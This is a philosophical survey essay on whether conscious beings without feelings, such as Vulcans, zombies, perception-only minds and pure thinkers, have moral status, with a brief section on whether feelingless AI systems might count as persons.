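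Acquaintance with something is not always valuable. Shepherd gives the example of a slight breeze on his arm, which he is directly aware of but which seems to have no moral importance. But acquaintance with something valuable may itself be valuable. If so, Vulcans could matter because consciousness acquaints them with valuable things.

It is hard to find enough such things. Many philosophers think that people are acquainted only with their own experiences, and most of the obviously valuable ones involve feeling. Shepherd can think of only a few that a Vulcan might have, such as a sense of selflessness during intense meditation or the experience of performing an action perfectly. These might give a Vulcan some moral significance, but they hardly explain why it should matter as much as a human.

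People may also be acquainted with things outside their experience. Shepherd applies a test from the philosopher Matt Duncan. Someone is acquainted with a thing if they seem to be aware of it, cannot on that basis doubt that it exists, and can rule out every sceptical scenario in which it doesn't. The self may pass this test, but a sunset or a friend's kindness does not, because one could be dreaming. Vulcans might also be acquainted with some moral truths, but Shepherd thinks defenders of consciousness still have to show this.

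Shepherd points out that even if they succeed, acquaintance is only one way for a mind to be in contact with valuable things. Knowledge is another, and it can come from testimony, inference or imagination. A zombie can apparently know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice was noble, and can plan its life accordingly. If Vulcans matter because they are in contact with value, zombies should matter too, unless acquaintance makes a moral difference that knowledge does not.

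Consciousness seems to make someone better off in some cases, such as hearing a symphony, but this example gives a defender of its value little help. Someone who has only read that a symphony is beautiful is missing something that a listener in the concert hall has, but much of what she is missing is enjoyment, which a Vulcan in the concert hall would miss too. We should instead compare a Vulcan that hears the symphony with one that has studied the score and correctly judges it to be beautiful. It is much less obvious that the first is better off.

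Chalmers suggests a different role for acquaintance. On his more speculative account, a being has to be acquainted with something, perhaps only with items in its own mind, for anything to mean anything to it. Acquaintance then makes it possible for research or friendship to be valuable for the being, even if the being isn't acquainted with either. This avoids the problem of finding enough valuable objects. It also blocks the step to zombies, because a zombie's knowledge would mean nothing to it. But Shepherd would want an argument that nothing can mean anything to an unconscious being, since that is the point in dispute.

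*Reality+* similarly says that with a zombie there is arguably "no one home to mistreat". Shepherd suspects that this idea explains much of the appeal of consciousness sentientism, but he thinks the idea is false. In his view, someone is home because a zombie has values, a personality and ambitions, however hard it is to imagine what its life amounts to.

### Vulcans without consciousness

Shepherd's second argument appeals directly to agency. If Vulcans matter because they have goals and act on them, zombies have an equal claim to matter. One reply is Roelofs's view that beings matter when conscious states give them reasons that others can take on through empathy. On this view, people can empathise with a zombie only by making a mistake, because zombies claim to feel things they do not feel.

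To remove the mistake, Shepherd imagines a zombie version of a Vulcan, called a Z-Vulcan. It has the Vulcan's goals, values and plans but doesn't mistakenly believe that it has feelings. When it seeks help with its research, it asks people to appreciate what it is trying to do and doesn't claim that failure would hurt. Shepherd finds no good reason to think that people owe empathy to the Vulcan but not to the Z-Vulcan.

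The Z-Vulcan is a better test of agency than Kagan's robots, since it does not plead or show anger. But it cannot be an exact duplicate of a Vulcan. A Vulcan has experiences but no feelings, and might say that it is having a vivid experience of red. An exact zombie duplicate would say the same, and would be wrong. An undeceived Z-Vulcan has to believe that it has no experiences. This probably makes it less sympathetic than a Vulcan, because a reader who hears it say "I have never experienced anything" may stop regarding it as a person, even though its goals haven't changed.

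Correcting the Z-Vulcan's beliefs also does not affect Roelofs's main claim, which is that only conscious states can make an action seem called for from a being's own point of view. If that is true, an undeceived Z-Vulcan still has no point of view for anyone to share, and is honest about lacking one. Shepherd denies the claim, because the Z-Vulcan's judgments of value guide its behaviour exactly as a Vulcan's do.

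He is "very tempted" to conclude that a being that knows what is valuable and plans accordingly deserves a chance to carry out its plans, whether or not it is conscious. That conclusion would not settle how much zombies matter or whether anything is good for them. In the end he considers any of the three main positions reasonable: that moral status requires feeling, that it requires only consciousness, or that it requires neither.

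### Whether an unconscious being can be an agent

All these comparisons assume that removing consciousness leaves agency intact. Smithies argued in 2012 that it does not. He thinks a state such as a belief can make other beliefs and actions rational only if its owner could examine it by introspection, and that introspection requires consciousness. On this view, a zombie would have no real beliefs, and its "plans" would merely cause its movements. Shepherd replies that an unconscious system could monitor and report its own states much as people do. He also cites evidence that people make inferences and adjust their actions rationally using states they are not conscious of.

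Mogensen considers two ways in which self-government in particular might require consciousness. The first relies on scientific theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theories, a state becomes conscious when a central system makes it available to the mind's many specialised systems. A being may need something like this to act on all its reasons together, rather than having separate systems drive its behaviour. According to higher-order theories, a state becomes conscious when another state represents it. To evaluate one of its desires, a being must be able to represent that desire. On either kind of theory, an agent like Artemis might have to be conscious.

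Mogensen takes these arguments seriously but sees gaps in both. An agent might have a unified point of view without specialised systems that need coordinating. Reflecting on a desire might require only a thought about it, while consciousness requires something more like an inner sense.

Even if an autonomous zombie is impossible, people can coherently imagine one, just as they could imagine water without hydrogen before they knew what water was. Mogensen suggests that a moral theory should arguably have acceptable implications for such cases too. For example, a theory of what people owe their parents should have sensible implications for a world in which someone had different parents, although many philosophers think nobody could have had different parents. So anyone who is sure that an autonomous zombie would not matter has some reason to doubt that autonomy alone is enough to make a being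 matter.

The second way involves rationality. When someone sees snow in the garden, what the experience is like seems to be part of what justifies her belief that it has snowed. People with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, can often guess correctly what is there, but they do not seem to be justified in believing it. Mogensen is inclined to think that all basic beliefs get their justification from conscious states. If so, a zombie's beliefs about its surroundings would be unjustified, and it would be too irrational to govern itself.

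This seems a weak basis for denying a zombie a say in what happens to it. Suppose a zombie refuses an operation after reading about the surgeon's poor record. Its beliefs are as accurate as a Vulcan's and respond to evidence in the same way. Unlike a blindsight patient, who has to guess and doesn't trust the guesses, the zombie relies on its eyes as confidently as anyone. Mogensen also offered his conditions as sufficient for autonomy, not necessary, so a being that lacks justified beliefs might still be autonomous.

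### Whether consciousness and agency count together

If zombies can be agents and still don't matter, or matter much less than Vulcans, agency might count only in combination with consciousness. Shepherd dismisses this as ad hoc. That charge is fair if the only argument for the combination is that it fits the verdicts about Vulcans and zombies, but not if there is an explanation of why the two features must be combined, or if the combination gives plausible results in cases that nobody used to construct it.

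Killing is an awkward case for Birch's registration proposal. A commuter could kill a Vulcan instantly, or in its sleep, and the Vulcan would never experience its goals being thwarted. If interests gain weight only when experience registers what happens to them, this killing should be no worse than killing a zombie with the same goals.

Birch can avoid this result by saying that the capacity for such experiences raises the being's status, even when it isn't having one. His phrase "step up in moral status" fits this reading. Affective sentientists have to say something similar, since they think the capacity for pain protects people who would die painlessly in their sleep. But the registration itself then no longer explains what is wrong with the killing. Birch would be claiming only that a being with this capacity matters more, which doesn't answer Shepherd's question of why the registration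 has to be conscious.

Chalmers's simpler suggestion, that desires without feeling are enough "in a conscious creature", faces a different problem. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine an unconscious artificial system that can already cooperate fairly and pursue its own conception of a good life. An upgrade then gives it about as much experience as a shrimp has and changes nothing else. If personhood required experience, this upgrade would turn something with the moral standing of a chair into a full member of society. They find this change in standing far out of proportion to its cause.

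A small change can have large moral consequences when it enables something else to count. A signature can turn a sheet of paper into a will that disposes of a fortune, because it shows that the owner has agreed to the contents. But a flicker of brightness in an artificial system shows nothing about the system's goals. The example is therefore a serious problem for any view that requires only that consciousness and agency be present in the same being.

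This problem is much less serious for views that require consciousness and agency to be connected. On Birch's proposal, an experience of brightness that registers nothing about the system's interests would not raise its status. Nor would it on Roelofs's view, because the brightness gives the system no reason to do anything. Chalmers can say something similar, because he thinks the experiences of thinking and acting, not just any experience, probably give Vulcans their status. If the upgrade made the system consciously aware of its plans and of how they were going, a large change in its status would seem less strange.

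On one view, consciousness is an enabling condition for autonomy to matter. Mogensen worries that this view resembles a prejudice. Whether it does depends on whether a zombie's refusal is the same as a Vulcan's. If a zombie refuses in every sense that matters, the worry is justified, because defenders of the view have not said why its refusal should count for nothing. If refusing involves seeing an action as something to resist, and only a conscious being can see anything in that way, then the zombie merely behaves as if it refused. In that case the view is principled, but the zombie lacks part of the Vulcan's agency as well as its consciousness.

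Comparing Vulcans with zombies cannot fully separate agency from consciousness. People who think zombies have complete agency can attribute the difference between their verdicts on the two to consciousness. But someone who thinks real agency is conscious can accept the same verdicts and still say that Vulcans matter because of their agency.

### Artificial Vulcans and artificial zombies

AI systems may become conscious before any have feelings. Chalmers notes that engineers have standard ways to build analogues of perception and thought into AI, but no agreed way to build in affect. Some researchers equate affect with the reward signal used to train certain systems, but there is little consensus on this. If affective sentientism is true, developers can avoid harming their systems by leaving affect out. But if Chalmers is right, they would be creating Vulcans, and treating those systems as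 tools could be a moral catastrophe.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that even an artificial zombie could be a person. They do not believe that current systems have the necessary capacities or will acquire them spontaneously, but they think developers may soon be able to design systems that have them. They imagine such systems working alongside humans under fair rules, then being told they will get no share of what they helped to produce because they have no experiences. They argue that nobody could justify those terms to the systems, since experience contributes nothing to fair cooperation. They also mention a more cautious position, that "robust agency" may be enough for moral status without consciousness but is a more controversial basis for it than consciousness. Anyone who accepts either position has a reason to study how well AI systems can form and revise their own goals, as well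 as whether they can suffer.

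## Keeping the consciousness and removing the agency: minds that only perceive

A Vulcan without consciousness is a zombie, and philosophers disagree about whether zombies matter. If we instead keep the Vulcan's consciousness and remove its agency, we are left with a mind that sees or hears but has no goals, makes no plans and does nothing. Like any Vulcan, it also has no feelings. If consciousness alone makes it monstrous to kill a Vulcan, this perception-only mind should matter too. Most of the philosophers who have imagined such a mind doubt that it does, although they are not all asking the same question.

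### Six cases

The simplest case comes from Lee's *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?* (2018), which describes two worlds with a single creature in each. One creature experiences slight brightness and nothing else. The other is never conscious, perhaps because it is always in a dreamless sleep. The worlds are otherwise as similar as possible. Lee asks whether the world with the experience is better, and finds it hard to see why it would be.

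In the same book as his family of robots, Shelly Kagan imagines a creature that occasionally experiences blue and experiences nothing else. According to *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review essay on the book, the creature also has no preferences about its experience. Kagan hesitates to say that the creature counts morally in its own right. In a passage that van der Deijl quotes in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025), he suggests that consciousness alone may not be enough for that.

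Smithies describes the Blob, an alien that looks like a blobfish, drifts on the ocean floor and cannot move itself. It has a thin stream of experience but is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. Smithies finds it highly implausible that the Blob is a welfare subject.

Mogensen imagines a filter feeder fixed to the sea-bed, whose entire mental life is a low, muffled tone that never changes. A similar organism that is not conscious grows next to it. He isn't sure the filter feeder has a higher moral status than its neighbour, and he thinks any difference must be small.

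Shepherd imagines a cerebral organoid, a small piece of lab-grown brain tissue, that scientists have coaxed into forming something like a visual cortex, with simple eye-like structures that let light stimulate it. It has vivid, intense and varied visual experiences but is entirely passive. Shepherd judges that it is not a welfare subject, that it has no moral status, and that any interests it has are like those of a plant.

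The last case is Chalmers's variation on Strawson's Weather Watchers, who care about the weather but do nothing about it. Chalmers's watcher perceives the world without caring, acting or thinking. He says it isn't obvious that this creature would have full moral status, but it may have partial status.

| Case | What the being has | What it lacks | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight brightness (Lee) | One faint visual experience | Feeling and all other experience | Is the world better for containing this experience? | Hard to see why |
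| Occasional blue (Kagan) | One colour experience, now and then | Feeling, preferences and all other experience | Does it have moral status? | Hesitates to say so |
| The Blob (Smithies) | Sensations, perceptions and simple thoughts | Feeling, caring and self-movement | Is it a welfare subject? | No |
| Filter feeder (Mogensen) | One unvarying tone | Feeling and all other experience | Does it have higher moral status than an unconscious neighbour? | Unsure, and not by much |
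| Visual organoid (Shepherd) | Vivid and varied vision | Feeling, thought and action | Is it a welfare subject, and does it have moral status? | No to both |
| The watcher (Chalmers) | Perception of the world | Feeling, motivation, thought and action | Does it have moral status? | Perhaps partial status |

Kagan has no doubt that it would be wrong to kill the robot child, which has agency but no experience, yet he is reluctant to say that a creature with experience but no agency matters morally. Anyone who shares both reactions has a reason to think that agency, rather than consciousness, explains the verdict about Vulcans. But the comparison is uneven, because the robots have art, friends and families, while the creature experiences only one colour.

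### Value, welfare and moral status

Lee's verdict is about whether the experience of brightness is good for its own sake, not about moral status. He says explicitly that he is making no claims about what is right or wrong. Smithies also allows that consciousness may make a world better without being good for the Blob.

In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (2025), Lee imagines a being called Zero that can experience only gray. The gray is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and Zero has no capacity for desire, knowledge or anything else that might make a life go well. Lee argues that Zero's experience has no value, but that Zero is still a welfare subject, with a welfare level of exactly zero. He compares Zero to a photon, which has zero electric charge, whereas it makes no sense to ask about the charge of the number three.

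To support this, Lee arranges some equally simple beings in a line. Happy, at one end, only ever feels pleasure, and Unhappy, at the other, only ever feels pain. The feelings get weaker towards the middle, where Zero stands. Every other being in the line is clearly a welfare subject, so Lee sees no good reason to exclude Zero. Zero's welfare can never rise or fall, but that doesn't disqualify it either. The welfare of another being, Balanced, is also stuck at zero, because its only possible experience is a mixture of pleasure and pain that exactly cancel out, and Lee thinks Balanced is clearly a welfare subject.

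Smithies could reply that Balanced has feelings and Zero does not. The line ranks beings by how good or bad they feel, and its midpoint is the only place where a being feels nothing, so someone who ties welfare to feeling would expect a break there. Lee concedes that it is neither obviously true nor obviously false that Zero is a welfare subject. He suggests accepting whatever the theory that best handles clearer cases implies about Zero. If he is right, we can't use Zero to choose between the theories.

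Lee also assumes that every welfare subject has moral status, which implies that Zero does too. It is unclear what that status would protect, because if nothing can be good or bad for Zero, killing it takes nothing good from it.

Van der Deijl uses the term "Neutral" for any conscious being whose experience contains nothing good or bad for it. Suppose someone can either give an unconscious robot a module that makes it conscious, with mostly good experiences, or give a Neutral a therapy that provides the same range of experiences. Van der Deijl thinks it would be unfair to pass over the Neutral to create a new subject. He argues that the Neutral already has a welfare level, because being a Neutral is neither good nor bad. There is no answer to how good it is to be the robot. He concludes that any conscious being has moral status.

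His verdict is the opposite of Shepherd's, but his example doesn't specify what else is in the Neutral's mind. The word "therapy" may lead readers to picture a patient who understands the offer. If the Neutral were Mogensen's filter feeder, the charge of unfairness would be much less convincing. The therapy would produce a creature with a rich emotional life and so little in common with the filter feeder that it is hard to say whether the filter feeder had been benefited or replaced.

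### Whether the Blob can think

Chalmers says that the Blob has "occasional experiences of brightness and nothing more", whereas in Smithies's paper it has sensations, perceptions and thoughts about itself and its surroundings. When it sees something red, it might think "That is red", or even "That looks red to me".

The earlier of the two available versions of the paper, Smithies's *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, already gives the Blob the same thoughts in almost the same words, so a revision between them does not explain the difference. Chalmers may have been remembering an even earlier version, or merged the Blob with Lee's creature, which he mentions in the next sentence. He does discuss "blobs that can think", but as a further possibility that Smithies raises.

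The discrepancy matters because Chalmers treats the two creatures very differently. He is unsure about a blob that experiences only brightness, but he believes a blob that can consciously think has moral status, perhaps even full status. So he and Smithies nearly agree about the creature in Chalmers's summary but disagree sharply about the one in Smithies's paper.

Smithies's version is also a worse test of perception alone, but the verdict on it, if right, supports the stronger conclusion that perception and thought together are not enough for welfare. Chalmers considers this verdict less intuitive than the one about brightness. But his view gives the Blob's very simple thoughts a great deal of weight. On that view, a creature that only sees red might have partial status at most, while one that also thinks "That is red" might matter as much as a human. This resembles the problem of the artificial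 system that becomes a person when an upgrade gives it the experience of a shrimp. Chalmers recognises a related difficulty, that many animals may turn out to have conscious thoughts, and says that full status might then require something more.

Smithies supports his own verdict by asking what could make the Blob's life go better or worse. Moving red objects closer does not benefit it, and taking them away does not harm it. Destroying it does not seem to harm it either, since it is indifferent to its own existence.

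An obvious objection is that destroying the Blob deprives it of consciousness. Smithies mentions Charles Siewert's thought experiment about an operation that would remove all of a person's experience but leave their behaviour unchanged. Many people would refuse the operation, which suggests that they value being conscious. Smithies thinks they value particular kinds of experience, such as the pleasures of wine and philosophy, rather than consciousness itself. If he were going to spend the rest of his life in a coma, he would not care whether he was unconscious or had a monotonous tune stuck in his head.

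The tune is a poor stand-in for neutral experience because most people find a tune they can't get rid of annoying. It is also a very limited experience. Someone who shares Smithies's indifference to the tune might still prefer a lifetime of vivid and varied scenes to nothing, even if the scenes gave them no pleasure. A test of whether consciousness matters without agency should therefore use a mind with rich conscious experience.

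### Rich experience without agency

Unlike Lee's creature, a Vulcan has goals and can reason about them. It also has far more experience than the creature. If the Vulcan matters and the creature does not, either difference might explain why.

Shepherd's organoid has visual experience as vivid, intense and varied as one likes, so anyone who still judges that it has no moral status can't be reacting to a shortage of it. That makes the organoid a better control than a being that experiences only a single colour or tone.

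The organoid is an imperfect control because it lacks more than agency. Unlike a Vulcan, it also has no conscious thoughts and no experience of acting. The judgment that it lacks moral status is therefore evidence against the claim that rich perception is enough for moral status, but it does not show whether the reason is the organoid's lack of agency or its lack of conscious thought.

Shepherd also has an argument that does not depend on imagining the organoid. A defender of consciousness could say that experience gives a being moral status only once it is rich enough, which would include Vulcans and exclude Lee's creature. Shepherd's doubt about the value of a Vulcan's varied experiences applies here too. If experiencing slight brightness has no value, and neither do other sights, sounds and thoughts, it is unclear why adding them together would produce something valuable.

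This is a demand for an explanation, not a proof that there can't be a threshold. A whole can have properties that its parts lack, as a melody does. Perhaps the threshold depends on how experiences connect, for instance when a creature recognises a bird it saw yesterday. But recognition and memory are close to thought, so a defender who explains the threshold this way is now relying on cognition rather than on the richness of experience.

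The heap argument also assumes that the first item is worth nothing, and intuition may not be precise enough to show this. If the experience of brightness were worth a millionth as much as a Vulcan's conscious life, most people would presumably judge it worthless, but a million times as much experience could still matter a great deal. Lee discusses a view of this kind, on which the value of consciousness increases with its quantity, and prefers it to the other views on which consciousness is valuable in itself.

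One of those other views gives consciousness a substantial value however little of it there is. Lee objects that a creature whose whole life was mild pain could then be better off than an unconscious one, which he finds implausible. Another view makes the value so small that the faintest pain outweighs it, and Lee thinks consciousness would then hardly matter. Letting the value grow with quantity avoids both problems, but it requires a way to measure how much consciousness a being has. Lee suggests counting either the basic experiences that make up a being's total experience or the dimensions along which that experience can vary, though many philosophers doubt that either can be counted.

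If the measure existed, a mind with vivid and varied vision would presumably score quite highly. So Shepherd's verdict on the organoid is evidence against this view, even if his heap argument is not.

Chalmers can resist the heap argument at a different point. Shepherd includes experiences of thinking among the items with no value. Chalmers believes a capacity for conscious thought is enough for moral status, so for him adding thought to the heap is different from adding another colour or sound.

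Shepherd also considers aesthetic richness. Some experiences may be beautiful or profound even when they give no pleasure. He grants that the organoid's mind might be interesting somewhat as an artwork is, although nobody else could ever appreciate it. He adds that a world containing such minds might be better than one without any consciousness. As with G. E. Moore's beautiful world, the fact that the world is better would not show that anyone in it has moral status.

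### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers is reasonably confident that a capacity to experience thinking, or a capacity to experience acting, is enough for moral status. He is only somewhat inclined to think that a bare capacity to see light or hear sound is enough for partial moral status, and he admits that this intuition is much weaker and may be wrong.

He is weakly inclined this way because any experience may bring some meaning or acquaintance with it, and so allow a being to engage meaningfully with the world. This reason suits the watcher better than the filter feeder. A creature that sees clouds gather is in touch with something outside itself, but the filter feeder learns nothing about its surroundings from a tone that never changes.

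Smithies denies that the Blob has welfare by appealing to the Resonance Constraint, the principle that something can be good for a being only if it connects with what that being finds attractive or cares about. Chalmers replies that consciousness may be good for a being that has no attitude towards it, in which case the constraint is false. He also thinks that even if the constraint is true, a sufficiently rational blob would find its experience attractive.

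Railton's wording allows the second reply, since he asks what people would find attractive if they were rational and aware. But making the filter feeder rational would restore much of what the example was designed to remove. It is also hard to know whether the improved creature would find its tone fascinating or tedious, or neither if it still had no feelings. Chalmers does not claim to have refuted the constraint, and he says it at least suggests a case against the blob's moral status that needs an answer.

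If Chalmers had to exclude blobs, he would fall back on his narrower view, which requires affective, cognitive or agentive consciousness. That view still includes Vulcans, so denying moral status to minds that only perceive does not directly support affective sentientism. Denying them status does count against the claim that any consciousness is enough for partial moral status, which is one half of the two-level view that attracts him. He calls the two-level view a useful starting point and says neither half is obvious.

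He concedes that cognitive and agentive consciousness probably "do the work in the Vulcan case". So on his account, the Vulcan's ability to see and hear is probably not what makes killing it so serious. The verdict still favours consciousness over feeling as the basis of moral status, but it is little evidence that every kind of consciousness matters.

The concession also leaves a different confound, because a Vulcan's reasoning and acting always come with the experience of reasoning and acting. The case therefore can't show whether the activities or the experiences of them are important. Minds that only perceive can't show this either, because they lack both. Zombies reason without the experience of reasoning, and Chalmers thinks they matter much less than humans, if at all. Overall, he gives little weight to reasoning alone or perception alone and a great deal to conscious reasoning. This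 is what one would expect if consciousness and agency interact, although it would also fit a view on which conscious thought matters by itself.

### Confounds in the cleaner cases

Lee warns about two confounds in his own example. The first is that people may report what they like instead of what they think is valuable. Many would prefer a world full of light to a completely dark one, but few believe that light is good for its own sake. A preference for the world with the brightness experience could likewise reflect only what people like.

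Lee also warns that nobody can imagine consciousness without imagining some particular experience, so a verdict about the creature might be about the brightness it experiences rather than its consciousness. He suggests repeating the test with a low rumble, a salty taste or a bare sensation of touch. If the verdict stays the same, people are more likely to be responding to consciousness itself, although they could still value each experience for its particular character. Kagan and Mogensen in effect repeat the test with blue and a tone, and both reach roughly Lee's conclusion. Some of Lee's readers told him that consciousness obviously has no value of its own, others found the opposite view more intuitive, and others were unsure.

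The philosopher Jonathan Glover, whom Lee quotes, identified a confound that works in the other direction. He suspected that people are attracted to valuing mere consciousness only when they fail to distinguish it from more sophisticated forms. If he is right, removing thought and agency corrects a mistake, and the weaker intuitions that remain are more accurate.

Lee also cites Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, who question whether a "bare stream of consciousness" of random, neutral sensations could involve any interests. Their description may make it hard to see that anyone is having the sensations. In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan (2021) imagines "unconnected individuals", who feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires or intentions. He uses them to argue that reasons to prevent suffering vary in strength with the victim's moral status. If lacking memory and intentions can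 weaken concern even for a being in pain, it could also weaken concern for one that only sees.

The remaining confounds are inferred from how the examples are built and are not objections these authors raise. The beings are simple and strange, and most people care little about such beings. The filter feeder is fixed to the sea-bed, the organoid is a piece of laboratory tissue, and neither has a face. One could test for this by imagining the organoid's visual mind in the body of a friendly dog that lies still and watches the garden. If people then wanted to protect it, the body would be affecting their verdict.

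Simplicity and strangeness can't explain everything, though. Lee's lone creature in pain is as simple and strange as his creature that sees brightness, and Smithies thinks it would be better for the one in pain not to be conscious. But people may care enough about severe pain to overcome a bias that would hide a slight moral status. A fairer test would compare the filter feeder's neutral tone with a very faintly unpleasant one. If people cared hardly any more about the filter feeder when the tone was unpleasant, their verdict on the neutral tone would be weak evidence that feeling is what matters.

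Readers may also doubt that the beings are conscious. Unlike a Vulcan, which can describe what it sees, an organoid gives no sign of experience, so readers have only the author's word that it has any. Someone who thinks that brain tissue in a dish couldn't see anything will judge it as an unconscious object. Kagan's robots have the opposite problem, because they act so much like people that readers may find it hard to believe they feel nothing.

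People who imagine these minds from the inside tend to add feelings that the beings don't have. Most who try to imagine hearing one tone forever will think of boredom or even torture, and those who imagine a stream of brilliant colours may feel delight. These added feelings probably make the beings seem to matter more than they do. Imagining the organoid from the outside avoids this, but then people picture only a lump of tissue, which may make it seem to matter less than it does.

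Finally, the questions asked about these minds differ from the one asked about Vulcans. Chalmers asks whether someone may kill a Vulcan to save an hour, while Lee compares whole worlds and Smithies asks about welfare. The cases would be comparable if a commuter could save the hour by destroying Shepherd's organoid. Someone who thinks this is fine, but who would not kill a Vulcan to save an hour, has answered the same question differently for the two beings. This test could still miss a small moral status, because even an hour might outweigh it.

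Mogensen's comparison with an unconscious neighbour is better at detecting a small difference. Suppose a laboratory has room for only one of two organoids. Both respond to light in the same way, but only one has visual experiences. Many people might keep the conscious one. That would suggest that experience has some value, but they might be keeping the organoid as they would a rare painting. If they would be just as satisfied to replace it with a new organoid with equally vivid experiences, they probably value the experiences rather than the being that has them.

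## Pure thinkers and people with neutral experience

A mind that only sees or hears lacks both thought and goals, so we can't learn from it which of the two makes a Vulcan matter. Some philosophers have tried to separate thought from goals by imagining minds that think but want nothing. Others imagine people who stop feeling anything good or bad, or ask what someone would choose if they were about to lose those feelings.

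### Minds that only think

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, defines a pure thinker as a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a related case, the flying man, who comes into existence fully grown, floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so they cannot feel each other. The man would affirm that he exists, but not that he has limbs or that there is anything outside him. On a common reading, Avicenna was arguing that the self is distinct from the body.

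The flying man isn't quite a pure thinker. As Chalmers points out, the man would be able to see if someone uncovered his eyes, and he may still sense the position of his body. Nothing in the story rules out feelings either, so he might well be terrified.

A pure thinker could prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, judge that it exists and speculate about what causes its thoughts, but it could not fully grasp what redness, loudness or pain is. Chalmers concedes that its life would probably not be much fun. He thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think, but finds no good reason to call pure thinkers impossible.

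That definition removes only the senses and imagery. When Chalmers discusses moral status, he also removes all feeling and all motivation to act, leaving a being with rich conscious thoughts about subjects such as mathematics and philosophy. He judges that killing it would be a very serious wrong, comparable to killing an ordinary human.

Smithies sees no welfare value in conscious thought as such, and he denies moral status to his thinking Blob. But the Blob's thoughts are very simple, so the pure thinker is a harder test for his theory. Someone could agree with Smithies about the Blob and with Chalmers about the pure thinker, but Smithies can't, because on his theory a being with no disposition to feel pleasure has no welfare, however well it thinks. A pure thinker that discovers new mathematics therefore has no more moral status, on his theory, than the Blob.

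Chalmers's verdict may partly reflect admiration for intelligence. Most people would regret losing a great mathematician's unwritten work, but that loss is different from the wrong done to the mathematician. Readers may also imagine the pure thinker feeling the curiosity and satisfaction that they feel when they solve a problem. One could check for this by imagining a pure thinker that only counts upwards, consciously judging that each number is one more than the last. If killing the counter seems much less serious, the original verdict depends on the thinker's sophisticated reasoning and not just on its conscious thought.

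### Weather Watchers

Pure thinkers are so unlike any familiar creature that it may help to consider beings that also have senses. Strawson's Weather Watchers may hope for sunshine and be disappointed by rain, but they never act on these feelings. Smithies accepts that whether they get the weather they want may affect how well their lives go, so the case suggests that a being can matter without being able to act. It is weak evidence about emotionless beings, because the Weather Watchers have emotions.

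Chalmers therefore imagines a more extreme case, in which beings perceive and think about the world but have no feelings or motivation. He is inclined to say that they have moral status too.

| Being | Perceives | Thinks | Feels | Wants anything | Acts on the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | yes | yes | no | yes, if goals without feeling count | yes |
| Pure thinker | no | yes | no | no, by stipulation | no |
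| Strawson's Weather Watcher | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Chalmers's Weather Watcher | yes | yes | no | no, by stipulation | no |

If Chalmers is right about the two beings that want nothing, then a being can have moral status without desire and without the motivating consciousness that Roelofs requires. This depends on whether stipulating that a thinking mind has no desires removes all of them.

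### Whether the desire is gone

Chalmers himself points out that a pure thinker performs mental actions even though it never moves, because judging is something a mind does. It also seems to have some motivation to perform them, and arguably it consciously wants to think about mathematics. He suggests there might be a pure thinker with no such desire, only a brute disposition to think, but he is less sure that this is possible.

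Rich thought is harder to separate from desire than simple thought. A sum or a phrase can run through someone's head while she is trying to sleep, without her wanting it there. But to prove a theorem, a thinker has to keep to the question, notice when one approach has failed and try another, which is hard to describe without saying that she is trying to find a proof. Wondering whether a claim is true also seems to involve at least a slight wish to know.

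An example in Kriegel's *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* suggests how such a wish might affect the verdict. Two Vulcan physicists in different worlds have exactly the same experiences and arrive at the same theory of everything on the same evidence, but the theory is true in only one of the worlds. Kriegel thinks the physicist who is right has the better life, and remarks that this is the life both of them are trying to have. If so, part of the value of their thinking may come from achieving something they set out to do, and a pure thinker that has set out to do nothing would lack that part.

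Whether a brute disposition to think counts as a desire depends on the theory of desire. The disposition resembles Radioman's urge to turn on radios, except that it produces thoughts instead of movements. Smithies denies that Radioman wants to turn on radios, so he should also deny that the brute thinker wants to think. Chalmers is inclined to disagree about Radioman, so his view may imply that a pure thinker must have at least one desire, the desire to think.

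That need not undermine his verdict. Chalmers says that Radioman's urge provides at most a weak reason, and nobody would think that frustrating such an urge is comparable to killing a human. If killing a pure thinker is as serious as killing a human, a bare urge to think probably doesn't explain why, although a sincere interest in mathematics might. A better-controlled test would use a mind that experiences proofs as we experience scenes in a dream, with no sense of trying and no preference that they continue. Someone who still thinks it would be terrible to kill this being has good grounds for saying that conscious thought matters even without desire.

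Even this test does not remove rationality, because the mind still follows proofs. Replacing the proofs with a stream of unrelated conscious thoughts would bring the mind much closer to the Blob.

### Partial and full status

These verdicts fit the two-level view that Chalmers tentatively favours. On this view, a being has at least some moral status if and only if it is conscious, and full status if and only if it has conscious thought. A mind that only perceives would then matter somewhat, while pure thinkers and Vulcans would matter as much as humans do.

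Animals are a problem for the upper level of the two-level view. If a dog waiting at the door consciously thinks that its owner is about to come home, the dog would have the same full moral status as its owner. Chickens would also have full status if they have conscious thoughts, although Chalmers judges that killing a Vulcan is far more serious than killing a chicken.

Chalmers is willing to add conditions for full status, but he doesn't say which, and the choice affects what we can conclude from the pure thinker. When he discusses artificial systems, he gives special weight to those with rich conscious thought and rationality like a human's. Requiring humanlike rationality would probably exclude chickens and keep the pure mathematician. But the theory would then include the confound, because rationality would be part of what gives Vulcans their full status. Requiring plans for one's own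 life would exclude the pure thinker as well.

The upper level also makes conscious thought necessary for full status. If newborn babies can feel but do not yet have conscious thoughts, they have only partial status on this view. Many people would find that harder to accept than full status for dogs. Counting a baby's potential to think would avoid this result, but then the potential of other beings would need to count too.

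### Constanze

Imagining a human patient makes the question less strange, but it also introduces other influences on our intuitions. Van der Deijl describes Constanze, who is conscious but has a health condition that keeps the total value of her experience at zero for a long time. A treatment could give her good experiences like everyone else's. He thinks there is clearly a moral reason to give it to her, and that people who could easily provide it would wrong her by withholding it.

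Van der Deijl leaves the details of Constanze's case open so that it works on different theories of welfare, which means she isn't necessarily a Vulcan. If being conscious is good in itself, she must also have some bad experience that exactly cancels out that good. She feels no pleasure, but she might feel a little pain, which would give even an affective sentientist a reason to help her. For the case to bear on emotionless beings, we have to add that she feels nothing good or bad.

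Constanze's past may also influence the verdict. People who learn that an illness has taken away someone's capacity for joy naturally want to restore it. To remove this influence, van der Deijl supposes that she was born with the condition, and he finds the reasons to treat her just as strong.

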